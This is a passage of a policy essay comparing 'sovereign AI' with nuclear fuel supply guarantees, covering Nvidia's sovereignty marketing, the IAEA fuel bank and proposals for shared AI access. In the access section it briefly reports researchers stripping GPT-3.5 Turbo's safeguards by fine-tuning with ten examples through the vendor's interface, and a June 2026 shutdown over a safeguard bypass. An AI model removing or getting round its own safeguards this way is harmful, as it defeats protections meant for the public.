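This raises an obvious objection. If every state depends on others, it is hard to see how dependence can be a wrong done to some of them. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that the United States needs foreign minerals for its chips, China needs American semiconductor technology and the European Union needs American cloud services. They recommend "managed interdependence" and express it in a simple model. Let O be a country's openness to foreign AI, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation. Openness brings benefits of g·ln(1 + kO), which grow ever more slowly, and an exposure cost of pO, where g, k and p set the size of each. A government that puts weight α on sovereignty and weight λ on exposure chooses the openness that maximizes

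(1 − α)·g·ln(1 + kO) − λpO.

Setting the derivative to zero gives O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, provided the answer lies between 0 and 1. A more worried government, with a higher λ, opens up less, but it chooses complete isolation only if even the first step toward openness does at least as much harm as good, which happens when λp is at least (1 − α)gk.

The model is useful against the idea that sovereignty is all or nothing. However, its exposure cost depends only on how open a country is, not on whom the country depends on or whether they depend on it in return. That omission matters for the argument from power, because China can answer a ban on chips by withholding minerals, while a small country that runs its tax office on an American AI model has nothing comparable to withhold.

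Complete non-domination may be out of reach. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that it would require either equally powerful nations or a global sovereign to protect the weaker ones. But republicans treat freedom as a matter of degree, so a state can reasonably want less domination without hoping to end it. The objection refutes the demand for total self-sufficiency but not the complaint about one-sided dependence.

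### How a chip company spread the slogan

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Nvidia, an American chip designer with a commercial interest in promoting it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris conference in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI." *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) traces the term's global spread to February 2024, when Huang repeated the message at a summit in Dubai and Nvidia launched its sovereignty program. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, a definition that a country can meet with a data center full of Nvidia chips.

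Nvidia reportedly gets about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue, from sovereign AI. By June 2026 it had led or supported projects to build what it calls AI factories in at least 25 countries. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the big American firms' sovereignty products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on them. France's digital minister has used the term "sovereignty-washing" for such partnerships.

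Still, the demand for sovereignty predates the phrase "sovereign AI". Indigenous nations in Canada were asserting rights over their own data in 1998, and the Chinese government set out a doctrine of internet sovereignty in 2010. Huang gave governments a name for a worry they already had and sold them a product to address it. Nvidia's commercial interest in the phrase is a good reason to check what a buyer gets, but it does not show that the worry is mistaken.

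### The precedent of oil

Huang has also argued that a country should treat its data as a natural resource and should not export it for others to "refine" into AI and sell back. Iranians made the same complaint about their oil. Yew and colleagues use the history of foreign oil companies in the Middle East to assess such promises of sovereignty.

In the early twentieth century, British and American companies obtained concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over oil-bearing land in return for royalties. When Iranians protested about profits and working conditions, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP) often responded with a new formula for calculating the government's share. The formulas turned a dispute about who should control the oil into one about percentages. An agreement on access to AI could have the same effect if it led governments to bargain over prices and quotas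 but not over control of the models.

Aramco, then an American company, took a friendlier approach in Saudi Arabia, presenting itself as a partner in building a modern nation, much as Nvidia does today. The monarchy welcomed this story because it strengthened the king's authority.

A 1962 United Nations resolution declared that peoples have "permanent sovereignty" over their natural wealth, to be exercised for national development and the well-being of the population. The principle helped producing countries replace concessions with joint ventures, and many later nationalized their industries. But ownership did not give them full control, because governments still needed foreign experts. Local staff had mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machinery, while research and engineering stayed abroad.

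Yew and colleagues see the same danger in AI. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Its software for building models is free to download, but using it in a finished product requires a license that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Yew and colleagues therefore propose that governments ask whether training teaches general skills or only one vendor's tools. Saudi Aramco set a precedent after it was nationalized by scoring its suppliers on how many Saudis they trained, how much research they did in the country and how much they paid Saudi staff.

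Yew and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to the comparison. Oil companies came to buy something the host country had, whereas AI companies come to sell. This probably leaves AI importers in a weaker position than the oil states. A government could seize an oil field and keep pumping, because the company could not take the oil with it. If a government seized a data center, the chips would soon be outdated, and it would still need foreign suppliers for the next generation.

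The oil states also show that national control can leave ordinary people no freer. In Iran, nationalists bargaining with the foreign companies demanded more Iranian managers, not an end to repressive labor practices. When workers tried to form independent unions, the companies and the Iranian elite together treated them as a communist threat. A national AI champion could serve its government in a similar way, and Chatham House warns that sovereign AI can give governments tools to automate repression and surveillance.

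In Pettit's theory, a people is free only if no outside power dominates its state and its state does not dominate the people. He thinks foreign domination of a state is bad only because outsiders who control a state also control the citizens it is supposed to answer to. A democracy can therefore use the argument from power in full, but an autocracy cannot use it on its own behalf. An autocracy's citizens may have a real grievance against a foreign supplier, but a national model would remove that supplier's hold over them and strengthen their own government's.

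## The case for guaranteed supply: nuclear fuel banks

Supplier governments have mostly answered the argument from risk. If a recipient worries that its fuel may stop arriving, suppliers or an international body can guarantee the supply. The recipient would then gain no security by enriching uranium itself, but it would pay more for fuel and give its neighbors reason to suspect that it wanted a bomb.

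The cost argument is convincing for a country with only a few reactors. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), written by a group of independent experts, gives a market price of $90–110 per SWU. At that price, enrichment for a large reactor using 146,000 SWU a year would have cost about $13–16 million annually. The experts thought a centrifuge plant was so expensive to build that it made short-term economic sense only if it served a large fleet of reactors or could compete on the world market. Buyers also had plenty of choice, since the world's plants could produce about 50 million SWU a year and demand in 2004 was about 38 million. Over two years, one Finnish power station bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies.

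A national enrichment plant also covers only one of the four steps from ore to fuel. A state without its own uranium mines, conversion plant or fuel factory would still depend on other countries for those steps.

### From better contracts to shared plants

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, appointed an expert group in June 2004, four months after President Bush offered fuel to states that renounced enrichment. The experts looked for voluntary arrangements, ranging from stronger commercial promises to joint ownership.

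| Arrangement | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee by enrichment companies | Companies supply a customer whose usual supplier has refused it | Someone must pay for idle capacity, and a private firm's promise may not be credible |
| Guarantee by several governments | Governments reserve capacity and instruct companies to deliver | The supplier states may be too alike politically, and they keep their export vetoes |
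| Guarantee by the IAEA | The agency owns fuel or holds standing agreements with suppliers | The agency's member states have conflicting interests |
| Joint ownership of an old or new plant | Several states own the plant and share its output, as at Urenco and Eurodif | Cooperation may spread know-how, and the partners' needs may change |

The group recommended introducing these gradually, starting with better contracts and IAEA guarantees. It also considered a "virtual" fuel bank, in which suppliers would promise to deliver from their own stocks. That would be cheap and would not disturb the market, but the uranium would stay in the countries least trusted by worried buyers.

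In return, recipients would promise not to build or run enrichment and reprocessing plants, at least while the supply contract lasted. The experts did not think governments could soon make this promise a binding rule, and they acknowledged that such a rule would change the bargain in the NPT.

They also asked why a state with no interest in weapons might still want to enrich. The reasons they listed included reducing dependence on foreigners, bad experiences with suppliers, national prestige, industrial spin-offs and the hope of producing more cheaply than existing plants. They concluded that a supply guarantee would deal with the dependence and the bad experiences, while prestige would need other inducements. This conclusion is too optimistic about dependence, because a guarantee can remove the fear of a shortage, but a state that objects to a foreign supplier's power will want to know who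 controls the guarantee.

In February 2006 the United States proposed a larger exchange, the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. A few states with advanced nuclear industries would lease fuel to other countries and take it back after use, and in return the customers would not enrich or reprocess. Removing the waste would have been valuable to customers, since most countries have nowhere permanent to put it. But the IAEA's experts had already pointed out that few governments could persuade their voters to accept another country's waste. Sixteen countries signed the partnership's principles in September 2007, but by then the text said that participants would not give up any rights. The Obama administration abandoned the program's plans for reprocessing in the United States in 2009. A year later the members renamed the partnership the International Framework for Nuclear Energy Cooperation, and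 it continued mainly as a forum for discussion.

### How the bank in Kazakhstan works

The most international of the reserves is the IAEA's fuel bank. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, offered the agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to start the bank if governments gave another $100 million. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010) lists $50 million from the United States, €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. Kazakhstan offered a site at a metallurgical plant in Öskemen, for which it charges the IAEA one euro a year. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the donations cover the bank's estimated costs for 20 years. The bank opened in December 2019.

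The IAEA fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, containing roughly 61 tonnes of uranium. That is enough for three annual reloads of one large reactor. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, compares this with the more than 380 reloads that the market provides every year. The hexafluoride can be stored for a long time and made into fuel for many kinds of reactor, whereas manufacturers tailor finished fuel assemblies to a particular one. It is also the easiest form to enrich further, which helps explain the strict rules on its use.

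Under the IAEA's rules, a release would go as follows:

1. Exceptional circumstances interrupt the supply of enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant.
2. The state tries the market, other governments and any other source, and fails to find a replacement.
3. It applies to the IAEA. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the agency's latest safeguards report must have found no diversion of its declared nuclear material. The agency's Board of Governors must also have no safeguards issue concerning that state under consideration.
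4. The IAEA's Director General decides whether the request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed.
5. The state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
6. The plant in Öskemen sends the uranium by train toward a facility that can turn it into fuel.

The recipient may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. It may not enrich, reprocess or re-export the uranium unless the IAEA agrees. Rauf considers these conditions stricter than any country's export controls.

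While the IAEA was planning the bank, some supplier states wanted consent rights, which nuclear traders call "flags", over where uranium from their plants could go. IAEA staff objected that a bank could not credibly assure supply if the original supplier could block a delivery, and ElBaradei said in 2009 that the agency would buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. For a state worried about a supplier's power, the absence of such conditions is the bank's most important feature, because the uranium has already left the supplier's control and delivery depends on published criteria rather than the supplier's goodwill.

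The Board still has some discretion. It consists of 35 governments, including the main suppliers, and a state is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue about it. This is a sensible precaution against helping a state build a bomb, but it also means a political dispute on the Board could keep fuel from a country that needs it.

The bank also has practical gaps. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the nearest seaport, St. Petersburg, is thousands of kilometers away through Russia. In 2015 Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, agreed to carry the uranium without interference, and a route through China was under discussion. The bank doesn't supply finished fuel, and as the Azerbaijani news agency Trend pointed out, recipients have no guarantee that one of the few countries able to make fuel rods would agree to do so.

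### The Russian and American reserves

Russia created a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia in 2010, and the United States opened the American Assured Fuel Supply in 2011. Both are larger than the bank in Kazakhstan, but their uranium stays on the supplier's territory.

| | IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | Angarsk, Russia | American Assured Fuel Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes |
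| Enough for | Three reloads of a large reactor | Two full cores | About six reloads |
| Owner before release | IAEA | Russia | US government |
| Who approves a release | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General | US Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement for exports |
| Price | Full cost of restocking | Market price | Market price |

Russia pays to store and safeguard the Angarsk stock, which the IAEA valued at about $250 million. Under the plan described in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, the customer would pay the IAEA in advance and Russia would ship the uranium to St. Petersburg, where ownership would pass to the agency and immediately on to the customer. Russia has formally given up its veto by agreeing to supply the uranium whenever the Director General asks for it, but a state in a dispute with Moscow would still have to trust Russia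 to keep that agreement.

The American government has kept much more control over its reserve, which it made by diluting 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2011), a foreign power company must apply through an American supplier, which needs an export license and must show that the buyer's country has "good nonproliferation credentials". A Department of Energy committee reviews the request. American power stations may also use the reserve, and the department can decide whose request comes first, so a foreign buyer might have to compete with American ones in a worldwide shortage.

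Britain offered a legal promise instead of a stockpile. In *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, Harvey describes the original proposal, under which supplier states would give binding approval for exports in advance and the IAEA would act as guarantor. A version of the scheme took effect in March 2011. It reduces the supplier's power to refuse exports and does not require moving uranium into a stockpile, but the buyer must still rely on the supplier state to honor its commitment.

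### Why recipients objected

The NPT already separates the nuclear-weapon states from the rest, and many developing countries feared that fuel guarantees would add another division, between states that enrich uranium and states that can only buy it. In May 2009 the Non-Aligned states rejected "any attempts aimed at discouraging certain peaceful nuclear activities" on the grounds of their supposed sensitivity.

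The IAEA's Board normally works by consensus, but in November 2009 Russia asked for a vote on Angarsk. Twenty-three members voted in favor. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against, and India, Kenya and Turkey abstained. A diplomat told Horner that the states that withheld support feared the plan could "erode their Article 4 rights".

The IAEA's own bank passed more easily in December 2010. AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010) reports 28 votes in favor and none against, with Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstaining and Pakistan absent. This was partly because some strong opponents had left the Board, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* explains. Attitudes had also softened a little. Four of the abstainers had voted against Angarsk, and India moved from abstaining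 to voting in favor.

Few of the holdouts in 2010 were mainly worried about running out of fuel. Brazil, Argentina and Pakistan had enrichment programs to protect, and South Africa used to have one. Ecuador, Tunisia and Venezuela had no nuclear power stations, so they were voting on a principle.

The sponsors had to drop the demand that recipients renounce enrichment. Bush's offer in 2004 had made this a condition, and the experts in 2005 expected states to renounce enrichment for the length of a contract. Under Russia's proposal for Angarsk, participants would not have to give up any rights, even implicitly. Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*, an Associated Press report, quotes a Board document saying that states' rights, including the right to establish or expand their own production, "shall remain intact". A country can therefore qualify for the bank in Kazakhstan while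 building an enrichment plant.

This made the reserves acceptable, but the suppliers could only hope that a country with guaranteed fuel would choose not to enrich uranium. The suspicious states were right about the suppliers' motives. Harvey, who favors the reserves, writes that their promoters wanted fewer national enrichment plants and turned to inducements because a ban would be hard to negotiate. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) likewise describes the wider debate as largely a response to the risk that more countries would acquire the technology.

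Iran was not on the Board in 2010, and its envoy called the bank "a new problem". Iran's safeguards violations made it ineligible for the bank's fuel anyway. Harvey doubted that any reserve would persuade Iran to scrap enrichment plants on which it had already spent so much, so the guarantees had the least to offer Iran, whose case had prompted many of them.

### Reserves that nobody has used

No country is known to have received fuel from any of the three reserves. The company that hosts the bank in Kazakhstan says nobody has asked for the bank's uranium since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024) records a single application to the American reserve, which the applicant withdrew before the department acted. There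 is no equally direct statement about the Angarsk reserve.

The simplest explanation for the lack of withdrawals is that the market works. The Department of Energy says that a complete disruption, in which no supplier anywhere can provide the fuel, has never happened. But under such a strict test, a government could lose its usual supplier, spend months finding another and pay a much higher price without qualifying for help. Suppliers have cut off customers for political reasons in the past, so the lack of withdrawals shows only that buyers eventually found fuel, and they may still have been under pressure before they did.

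The reserves might also deter cut-offs, because a supplier gains little from withholding fuel that the customer can get elsewhere. This is plausible for a country with one or two reactors, but the whole stock in Kazakhstan would last only around six weeks in a country with 25 large reactors, about as many as South Korea has. The bank also cannot protect a state under investigation for breaking safeguards, the kind that suppliers have the best reason to cut off. The evidence can't settle whether the reserves deter cut-offs, because nobody can count the threats that suppliers decided not to make.

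The reserves may also have offered something few recipients had asked for. ElBaradei, the supplier governments and an American nonprofit led the effort, and by March 2010 no state had announced that it would join the Angarsk scheme. Harvey thought that few or none might join if they considered the market reliable enough. Concern about supply was real, and Italy had raised it during the NPT negotiations. But Italy wanted a steady supply, which is much more than a promise of fuel in an emergency.

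The suppliers mainly hoped that guarantees would reduce interest in enrichment, but this is hard to test. The experts in 2005 listed 13 countries with enrichment plants, and Rauf's list from 2015 contains the same 13 if Urenco's three home countries are counted separately. Both omit North Korea, which revealed a plant in 2010. So enrichment hardly spread while governments were negotiating the reserves, but it might not have spread without the negotiations either, and the bank in Kazakhstan had not yet opened. Almost any state with a clean safeguards record can use that bank, so there is no obvious group of similar states without access to compare with. The United Arab Emirates gave money to the bank and renounced enrichment, but it renounced enrichment as part of a wider agreement with the United States. Saudi Arabia and South Korea have continued to seek enrichment since the bank opened.

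The United States itself has not been content to rely on the market. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, reports that American power companies imported 81 percent of their enrichment in 2024, and that Russia supplied about 20 percent of the total. Congress banned Russian imports from August of that year, with waivers possible until the end of 2027, and the Department of Energy has awarded $900 million to one company to expand domestic enrichment of ordinary reactor fuel. The IAEA's experts noted in 2005 that France and the United States both wanted enough capacity to supply themselves, even though the market could already meet their needs. Small countries that distrust the market are taking the same view, but they would pay far more per reactor to act on it, because the United States can spread the cost of a plant over 96 large reactors.

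## The case for shared access to AI without shared control

A reactor uses up its fuel, but one trained AI model can serve users in many countries at once. AI suppliers can therefore offer other states everyday use of their models through an interface, rather than only an emergency reserve, while a few developers under government supervision keep the weights and do the training. Supporters hope this would spread most of the benefits of AI without spreading the ability to build dangerous systems.

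### Why use might be enough

The economic argument is that a country gains mainly from using AI, whoever trained it. A clinic that reads scans faster with a foreign model helps its patients as much as it would with a domestic one. GovAI expects that hardly anyone will need to build a system from scratch to benefit.

Price is an obstacle, but a shrinking one. In January 2025, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT would have cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Governments could also subsidize access, and developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, though customers in rich countries might then disguise their location to get the lower price.

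The safety argument is that a developer that keeps the weights can monitor how people use a model, refuse dangerous requests, and treat users differently. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Refusals based only on the question will block some honest researchers and let some criminals through, so Wybitul proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users.

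An interface is less secure than this suggests if customers can retrain the model through it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own interface, using ten training examples and costing less than $0.20. A developer can restrict retraining, but a country may need it to adapt a model to its language. The rules on who gets what access may also be unclear. In 2024, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* described developers' procedures for making these decisions as ad hoc and opaque.

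Suppliers also hope that access will encourage recipients to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues found that both the IAEA and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons attract members by helping them with peaceful uses. GovAI adds that a state credibly promised a share of the benefits has less reason to race to build risky systems of its own.

### What the main proposals would share

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced models and distribute them. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccines in low-income countries. The Collaborative could set fair prices, improve models for neglected languages and pay for education and infrastructure. More speculatively, it could offer access as a reward to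 states that tighten their AI regulation or restrict military AI.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be natural suppliers to the Collaborative, but they are frank about its problems. It would probably need to restrict the movement of its models' weights, and a model capable enough to protect countries against dangerous AI would itself be unusually dangerous if misused.

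In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with a "dual mandate" like the IAEA's, to promote a technology and police it. The agency would help countries with skills, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. It would also set safety standards and check that states follow them. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed those checks. The threat of losing access would be effective because chips go out of date too quickly for buyers to usefully stockpile them. A state could regain access by complying.

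This plan would let a compliant state buy the chips to train its own models, rather than only use models trained elsewhere. Belfield still expects critics to compare it to the NPT, as an unfair arrangement that lets only some states hold a dangerous capability.

GovAI compares options instead of designing one institution. Suppliers could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. Money is the most flexible, since the recipient can spend it on anything, including its own AI program. Under one proposal, developers would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Under another, an international fund would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

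Other proposals combine these elements differently. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single treaty-based developer that would distribute its advances to all members. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government offer money or monitored access to cutting-edge models in return for joining safety agreements. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes transferring technology and skills as well as money, while keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes well beyond access and calls for coordinated international management of computing power, data, algorithms and chips.

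The last column of this table follows from who would hold the models, chips or money.

| Proposal | What it shares | With whom | On what condition | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Models it buys or builds, with education and infrastructure | Underserved societies or a broad coalition of states | Possibly stricter regulation or limits on military AI | The Collaborative, or the developers it buys from and their governments |
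| Dual-mandate agency (Belfield) | Skills, infrastructure and joint projects; advanced chips under the linked agreement | For chips, states that pass its checks | Safety standards and monitoring | The agency for its own help; the exporting states for new chips |
| Access to AI systems (GovAI) | Applications, interfaces or open-weight models | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Varies with the supplier's aims | The developer or its government, except for weights already downloaded |
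| Financial proceeds (GovAI) | Cash, grants or dividends | People or governments abroad | Not settled | The donor or fund, for future payments |
| *MAGIC* | Research results and, later, more general AI | Members | Joining the treaty | The consortium |

### What suppliers have actually offered

The broadest offer so far is commercial. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, often free up to a limit. The companies decided which countries to exclude. GovAI found that all three excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and that only some excluded Venezuela, Libya or Myanmar.

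US government funding has been modest by comparison. The US export bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI, and in 2024 the government pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries.

Governments made a much broader statement, the New Delhi declaration, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The European Union and 89 countries, including every member of the G7, endorsed it (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) traces how the focus of this series of summits moved from the extreme risks of advanced AI at the first meeting in 2023 to spreading the technology's use.

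The declaration addresses access mainly through a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which Research ICT Africa (2026) describes as promoting affordable access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. The summit also launched a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another, and a collection of shared tools and benchmarks. But the official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, only takes note of the charter "as a voluntary and non-binding framework", so no country can use it to claim a particular model or amount of computing power.

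Two officials from India's AI program argue that developing countries need wider access to compute and data to go from "AI takers" to "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*.

China presents its offer partly in those terms. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Chinese companies also publish many open-weight models, which a recipient can keep. China Daily's *联大前主席：中国降低人工智能门槛利好发展中国家* (2026) summarizes an article in which María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the UN General Assembly, praises these models because they make it easier for countries to start using AI. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that message. But Espinosa also wrote that developing countries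 must not remain consumers and rule-takers, which applies to Chinese suppliers as much as American ones.

UN bodies have mostly offered advice and standards. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel advised in November 2026 that countries could use existing systems, adapt open ones or build their own. The UN has endorsed open AI models as a tool for development, and supporters want to certify some as digital public goods, which are open technologies that meet a common standard. But no AI system had been certified by July 2026, according to the United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026).

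### Which needs access meets

Access works best for health, education and productivity, because users benefit directly. GovAI particularly favors narrow applications, such as tools for clinics or farmers, which do a lot of good and are hard to turn into weapons. But even these services only help people who can get online, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet. Ho and colleagues concede that the obstacles for poor countries "run much deeper than access alone".

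The UN panel likewise thinks results depend on data, skills and institutions, whichever model a country uses. It considers well-managed local data the most reusable investment and currently the least funded. This supports the case for use over ownership. But the panel also thinks adapted open models can meet many needs and calls the wider productivity gains from frontier models uncertain, which weakens the case for renting a frontier model.

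Other needs are harder to meet through an interface.

The American order of June 2026 showed how little warning users may get before they lose access to a model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had to disable two models immediately. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way around one model's safeguards. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had still not explained the controls when it lifted them.

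**Bargaining power.** GovAI describes two ways suppliers could use benefit-sharing to coerce recipients. They could restrict technology that trade would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Or they could share generously until another country's public services relied on their models, then threaten to withdraw access. Access gives the recipient no similar power over the supplier, and little say in the rules. A UN survey of seven major international AI governance initiatives found that only the G7 countries belonged to all of them and 118 countries belonged to none. Developing nations were still calling for a greater role in September 2026, as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports.

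**Defense.** Suppliers could share tools that find security holes in power grids or detect cyberattacks, and they would benefit from doing so because attacks cross borders. They have much less reason to share tools for planning operations or developing weapons. GovAI considers excluding the capabilities most relevant to national security from shared access, though it doubts this would be easy. A defense ministry would also have reason to be cautious, because its questions could reveal its plans to whoever ran the model.

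**Language and values.** Private developers may neglect small languages or build in values that a society doesn't share. A Collaborative could pay to correct this, but it would still control the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that cheap access does not let a country adapt a model to its own language, laws and institutions. The UN panel thinks countries can develop useful language models at modest cost with open weights, rented compute and local data. This suggests that countries with this need more often require access to weights than the ability to train frontier models.

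Access therefore does more for patients, pupils and companies than for governments worried about their independence. Suppliers also compete with open-weight models, so they gain leverage only from what their own models do better, and that leverage shrinks whenever someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

### Making access harder to withdraw

Suppliers want access to persuade other states not to build dangerous systems, which requires a promise those states can rely on. They also want to be able to withdraw access from states that break safety rules. These aims are hard to combine, because the more a government can count on the service for its hospitals or tax office, the less it will worry about a threat of suspension.

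GovAI says suppliers need to back their commitments with credible assurances, but in 2025 it still listed the form of those assurances as something to be negotiated. Some of the repairs below have precedents in nuclear fuel and open-weight models.

| Repair | Closest version | Effect on suspension as a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a suspension | Not applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026 | A rule-breaker keeps access while it finds a substitute |
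| A treaty that limits the grounds for suspension | Exists for nuclear fuel, in Britain's promise to approve exports in advance | Remains for the listed offenses, if someone can establish a breach |
| A copy of the weights in escrow, held by a third party | Exists for nuclear fuel, in the IAEA bank | After release, the supplier can withhold only updates and newer models |
| Hosting in several states | Exists for open-weight models, which anyone may host | Fails if one host keeps the service running |
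| A recipient vote on suspension | Belfield describes chips that need every party's approval to start a training run, a related idea | Fails if the offender's friends can block it |

Advance notice, escrow and extra hosts protect a recipient from any suspension, including a justified one. A treaty or a vote can in principle distinguish a political cut-off from a justified sanction, but the outcome depends on who decides which it is.

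Suppliers would reasonably insist on an emergency exception to any notice period. If someone is using a model to attack a power grid, the developer needs to stop them within minutes. But the June 2026 order also cited national security, and a supplier that could declare its own emergencies would never have to give notice. An outside body would therefore need to review the evidence soon afterward and restore access if the evidence was weak. Developers could also suspend the offending accounts and leave the rest of the country connected. Punishing a government for breaking safety rules is less urgent and could wait for a hearing.

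Escrow is riskier for AI than for uranium. A reactor burns the fuel it receives from a bank, but a state that receives weights can copy them, strip out the safeguards and keep them forever. The custodian could reduce this risk by releasing the weights to a host in a third country, which would run the model for the recipient without handing it over. That host would need enough chips, and it might not want to defy the supplier's government. A model in escrow would also fall behind newer ones, so the recipient would avoid suddenly losing access, but the supplier could still punish it by withholding the next generation.

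The treaty banning chemical weapons offers a loose precedent for a vote. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria lost certain rights and privileges under the treaty after it used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors. But losing privileges in an international organization is far less painful than losing software that hospitals use every day, so states might hesitate to vote for the heavier penalty. A vote to continue access would also have no effect if the developer's own government ordered the developer to stop, unless the vote controlled something outside that government's reach, such as a copy on another host.

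The most workable compromise is probably to guarantee some services and leave others open to suspension. Suppliers could promise by treaty to keep narrow health and education tools running even during a dispute, and back the promise by placing copies on several hosts. They would give up little safety, because these tools are hard to misuse, and they would stop punishing patients for their government's conduct. Access to the most capable general models would remain conditional, so recipient governments would still depend on suppliers for the systems with the most military and economic value.

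## The case for capability at home under supplier conditions: the United Arab Emirates

Access through an interface leaves all the equipment with the supplier. Under conditional capability, the recipient holds the equipment, often as owner or part-owner, and gains experience with it, but the supplier keeps a say in how the recipient uses the technology. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has accepted such terms from the United States twice, for nuclear power in 2009 and for AI since 2024.

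### Reactors at home, fuel from abroad

Under American law, companies can export reactors or their main components only to countries that have a cooperation agreement with the United States. The UAE announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel at home, and its 2009 agreement with the United States made this policy binding. If the UAE builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied.

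In exchange, the UAE got a nuclear industry. A group led by South Korea's state power company, KEPCO, built four reactors at Barakah. Their design was based on American technology, so the project needed US consent. The reactors now generate about a quarter of the country's electricity. Abu Dhabi's state nuclear company owns 82 percent of the operating company, and KEPCO owns 18 percent. The IAEA inspects the site. The UAE buys its fuel abroad and in 2012 signed contracts with six companies, including American, French and Russian ones. Each reactor runs for about eighteen months between refuelings, so the UAE would have time to find another supplier if one cut it off.

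The UAE also worried that a neighbor might later get a better deal. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States promised terms no less favorable than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If Saudi Arabia, for example, won American consent to enrich, the UAE could ask for talks on amending its own agreement, though the minute does not guarantee that the talks would succeed.

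This was a good bargain for the UAE. Four reactors would hardly have justified an enrichment plant, and renouncing one reassured both suppliers and neighbors. A government that wanted the option to build a bomb, or that saw any foreign veto as an insult, would have judged it differently.

### Centrifuges the host cannot copy

Other nuclear arrangements go further and let a host have an enrichment plant on its territory. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, has a plant in each of the three countries and belongs in equal thirds to the British government, the Dutch government and two German power companies. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must agree unanimously on major questions such as transfers of technology, so no country can sell or share the technology alone.

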